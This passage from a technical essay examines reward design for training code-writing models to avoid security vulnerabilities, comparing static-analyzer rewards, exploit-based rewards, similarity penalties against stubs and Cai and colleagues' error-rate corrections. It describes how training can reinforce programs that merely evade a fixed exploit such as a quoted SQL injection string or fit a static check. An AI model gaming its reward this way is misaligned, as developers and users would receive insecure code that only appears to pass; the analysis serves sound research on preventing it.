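Selecting a subset of an analyzer's rules can't increase its recall. If a developer used only the XML rule as a reward, its verdicts might be quite accurate for XML, but the reward wouldn't penalize SQL injection.

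### Rewarding passed tests and failed exploits

The most thorough remedy is to base the reward on how the program behaves when it runs, instead of on the analyzer's verdict. A program earns the reward if it passes its functional tests and the exploits against it fail. This avoids false alarms, because using `subprocess` isn't penalized unless an attack succeeds. It can also catch a missing permission check, since a test can log in as one user and request another user's record.

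The evidence from training is encouraging. The attack-based reward FALCON beat the static-analysis reward REAL by more than ten percentage points on Le and colleagues' independent tests. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also bases its rewards on running code, and keeps a static taint check out of the reward so that models can't learn to fit the check.

Running programs takes much more time and setup than scanning them. Each web application needs a container, a database with suitable contents and time to start. If 10,000 tasks had eight programs each and each program took 30 seconds, one pass would take 667 machine-hours. That is manageable when spread over many machines. Writing the exploits is probably harder, because each new application needs its own.

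Testing programs with exploits also misses some vulnerabilities. Suppose the only attack tried on `find_customer` is the text `' OR '1'='1`. A program that rejects this exact text but pastes all other input into the query passes the test, although a slightly different attack would succeed. If the attacks stay the same throughout training, training can reinforce such programs, just as it can reinforce programs whose vulnerabilities an analyzer misses. Varying the attacks and reserving some for the final evaluation would reduce the problem.

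The functional tests are essential to this reward because every exploit fails against an application that nobody can reach. They help only as far as they cover the requested features.

Wu and colleagues train a code-writing model without running its programs. Their reward uses a model trained to detect vulnerabilities instead of a static analyzer. Instead of functional tests, it compares each new program with the one the code-writing model wrote for the same task before this training. A secure program gets a high reward only if it keeps the structure of the earlier one, and very short or empty code gets a penalty.

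This defence against stubs takes little effort, but it assumes that the earlier program was worth preserving. If that program never worked, resembling it doesn't make a repair good. A good repair can also require a new structure, as when a calculator needs a parser to replace `eval`. The detector itself can miss some cases.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Cai and colleagues keep the faulty checker and adjust its rewards. For an analyzer that gives 1 to unflagged programs and 0 to flagged ones, their first formula becomes

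corrected reward = (reward − miss rate) ÷ J

where the miss rate is one minus recall. With CodeQL's error rates on GPT-4o's programs (a miss rate of 66% and a J of 0.23), an unflagged program earns about 1.5 and a flagged one about −2.9. Secure programs go unflagged 89% of the time, so they earn 1 on average. Insecure ones go unflagged 66% of the time and earn 0 on average. Those are the rewards that a perfect checker would give.

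The correction restores the averages but adds no information about individual programs. Every program that CodeQL misses still gets the higher reward. Dividing by J also magnifies random variation, by a factor of more than four in this example. With the error rates measured for DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus, J is 0.02, and the reward for a single flag would be about −50. The formula is undefined when J is zero.

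In ordinary GRPO the correction has no effect, because the normalization within each group cancels any fixed shift or rescaling of a two-valued reward. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass the normalization. Even then, applying the same correction to every program changes the size of the average update but not its direction.

The second method avoids dividing by J and needs only the false-positive rate. It weights a flagged program by that rate minus one and an unflagged program by the rate itself. For CodeQL the weights are −0.89 and 0.11, so secure programs get an average weight of zero and insecure ones −0.23. This pushes the model away from insecure code without the extreme values.

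The main experiments use mathematics problems. In one, a simple rule-based checker rejected some correct answers because of their format, and a small model re-examined a sample of the rejections to estimate how often this happened. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.1% after training on the uncorrected rule-based rewards and 43.1% with the second correction, but only 29.6% when the small model judged every answer during training. The second correction raised the scores of the three smaller models by between 1.4 and 2.4 points.

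Both formulas assume that error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers break this assumption, and they tested a checker that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Both corrections still helped a great deal. But the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the experiment didn't cover the kind of error that makes an analyzer dangerous as a reward, which is always passing a certain class of bad programs.

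The rates also have to stay the same during training, or the developer has to keep measuring them. In the earlier example of eight customer lookups, the analyzer started with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%, so the first formula gives unflagged programs a reward of 1.5 and flagged ones −0.5. Once the model has switched most of its insecure queries to the `join` version, recall is 25%. If the formula still uses the old rates, secure and insecure programs earn the same average corrected reward, 1.

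Cai and colleagues update their estimate during training by re-examining rejected answers. For an analyzer, that would mean checking flagged programs for false alarms. The analyzer doesn't flag the `join` programs, so this check would never find them. To measure the miss rate, a developer would have to test a sample of unflagged programs throughout training, either by running exploits or by asking reviewers. The developer could then use those verdicts as the reward for the sampled programs.
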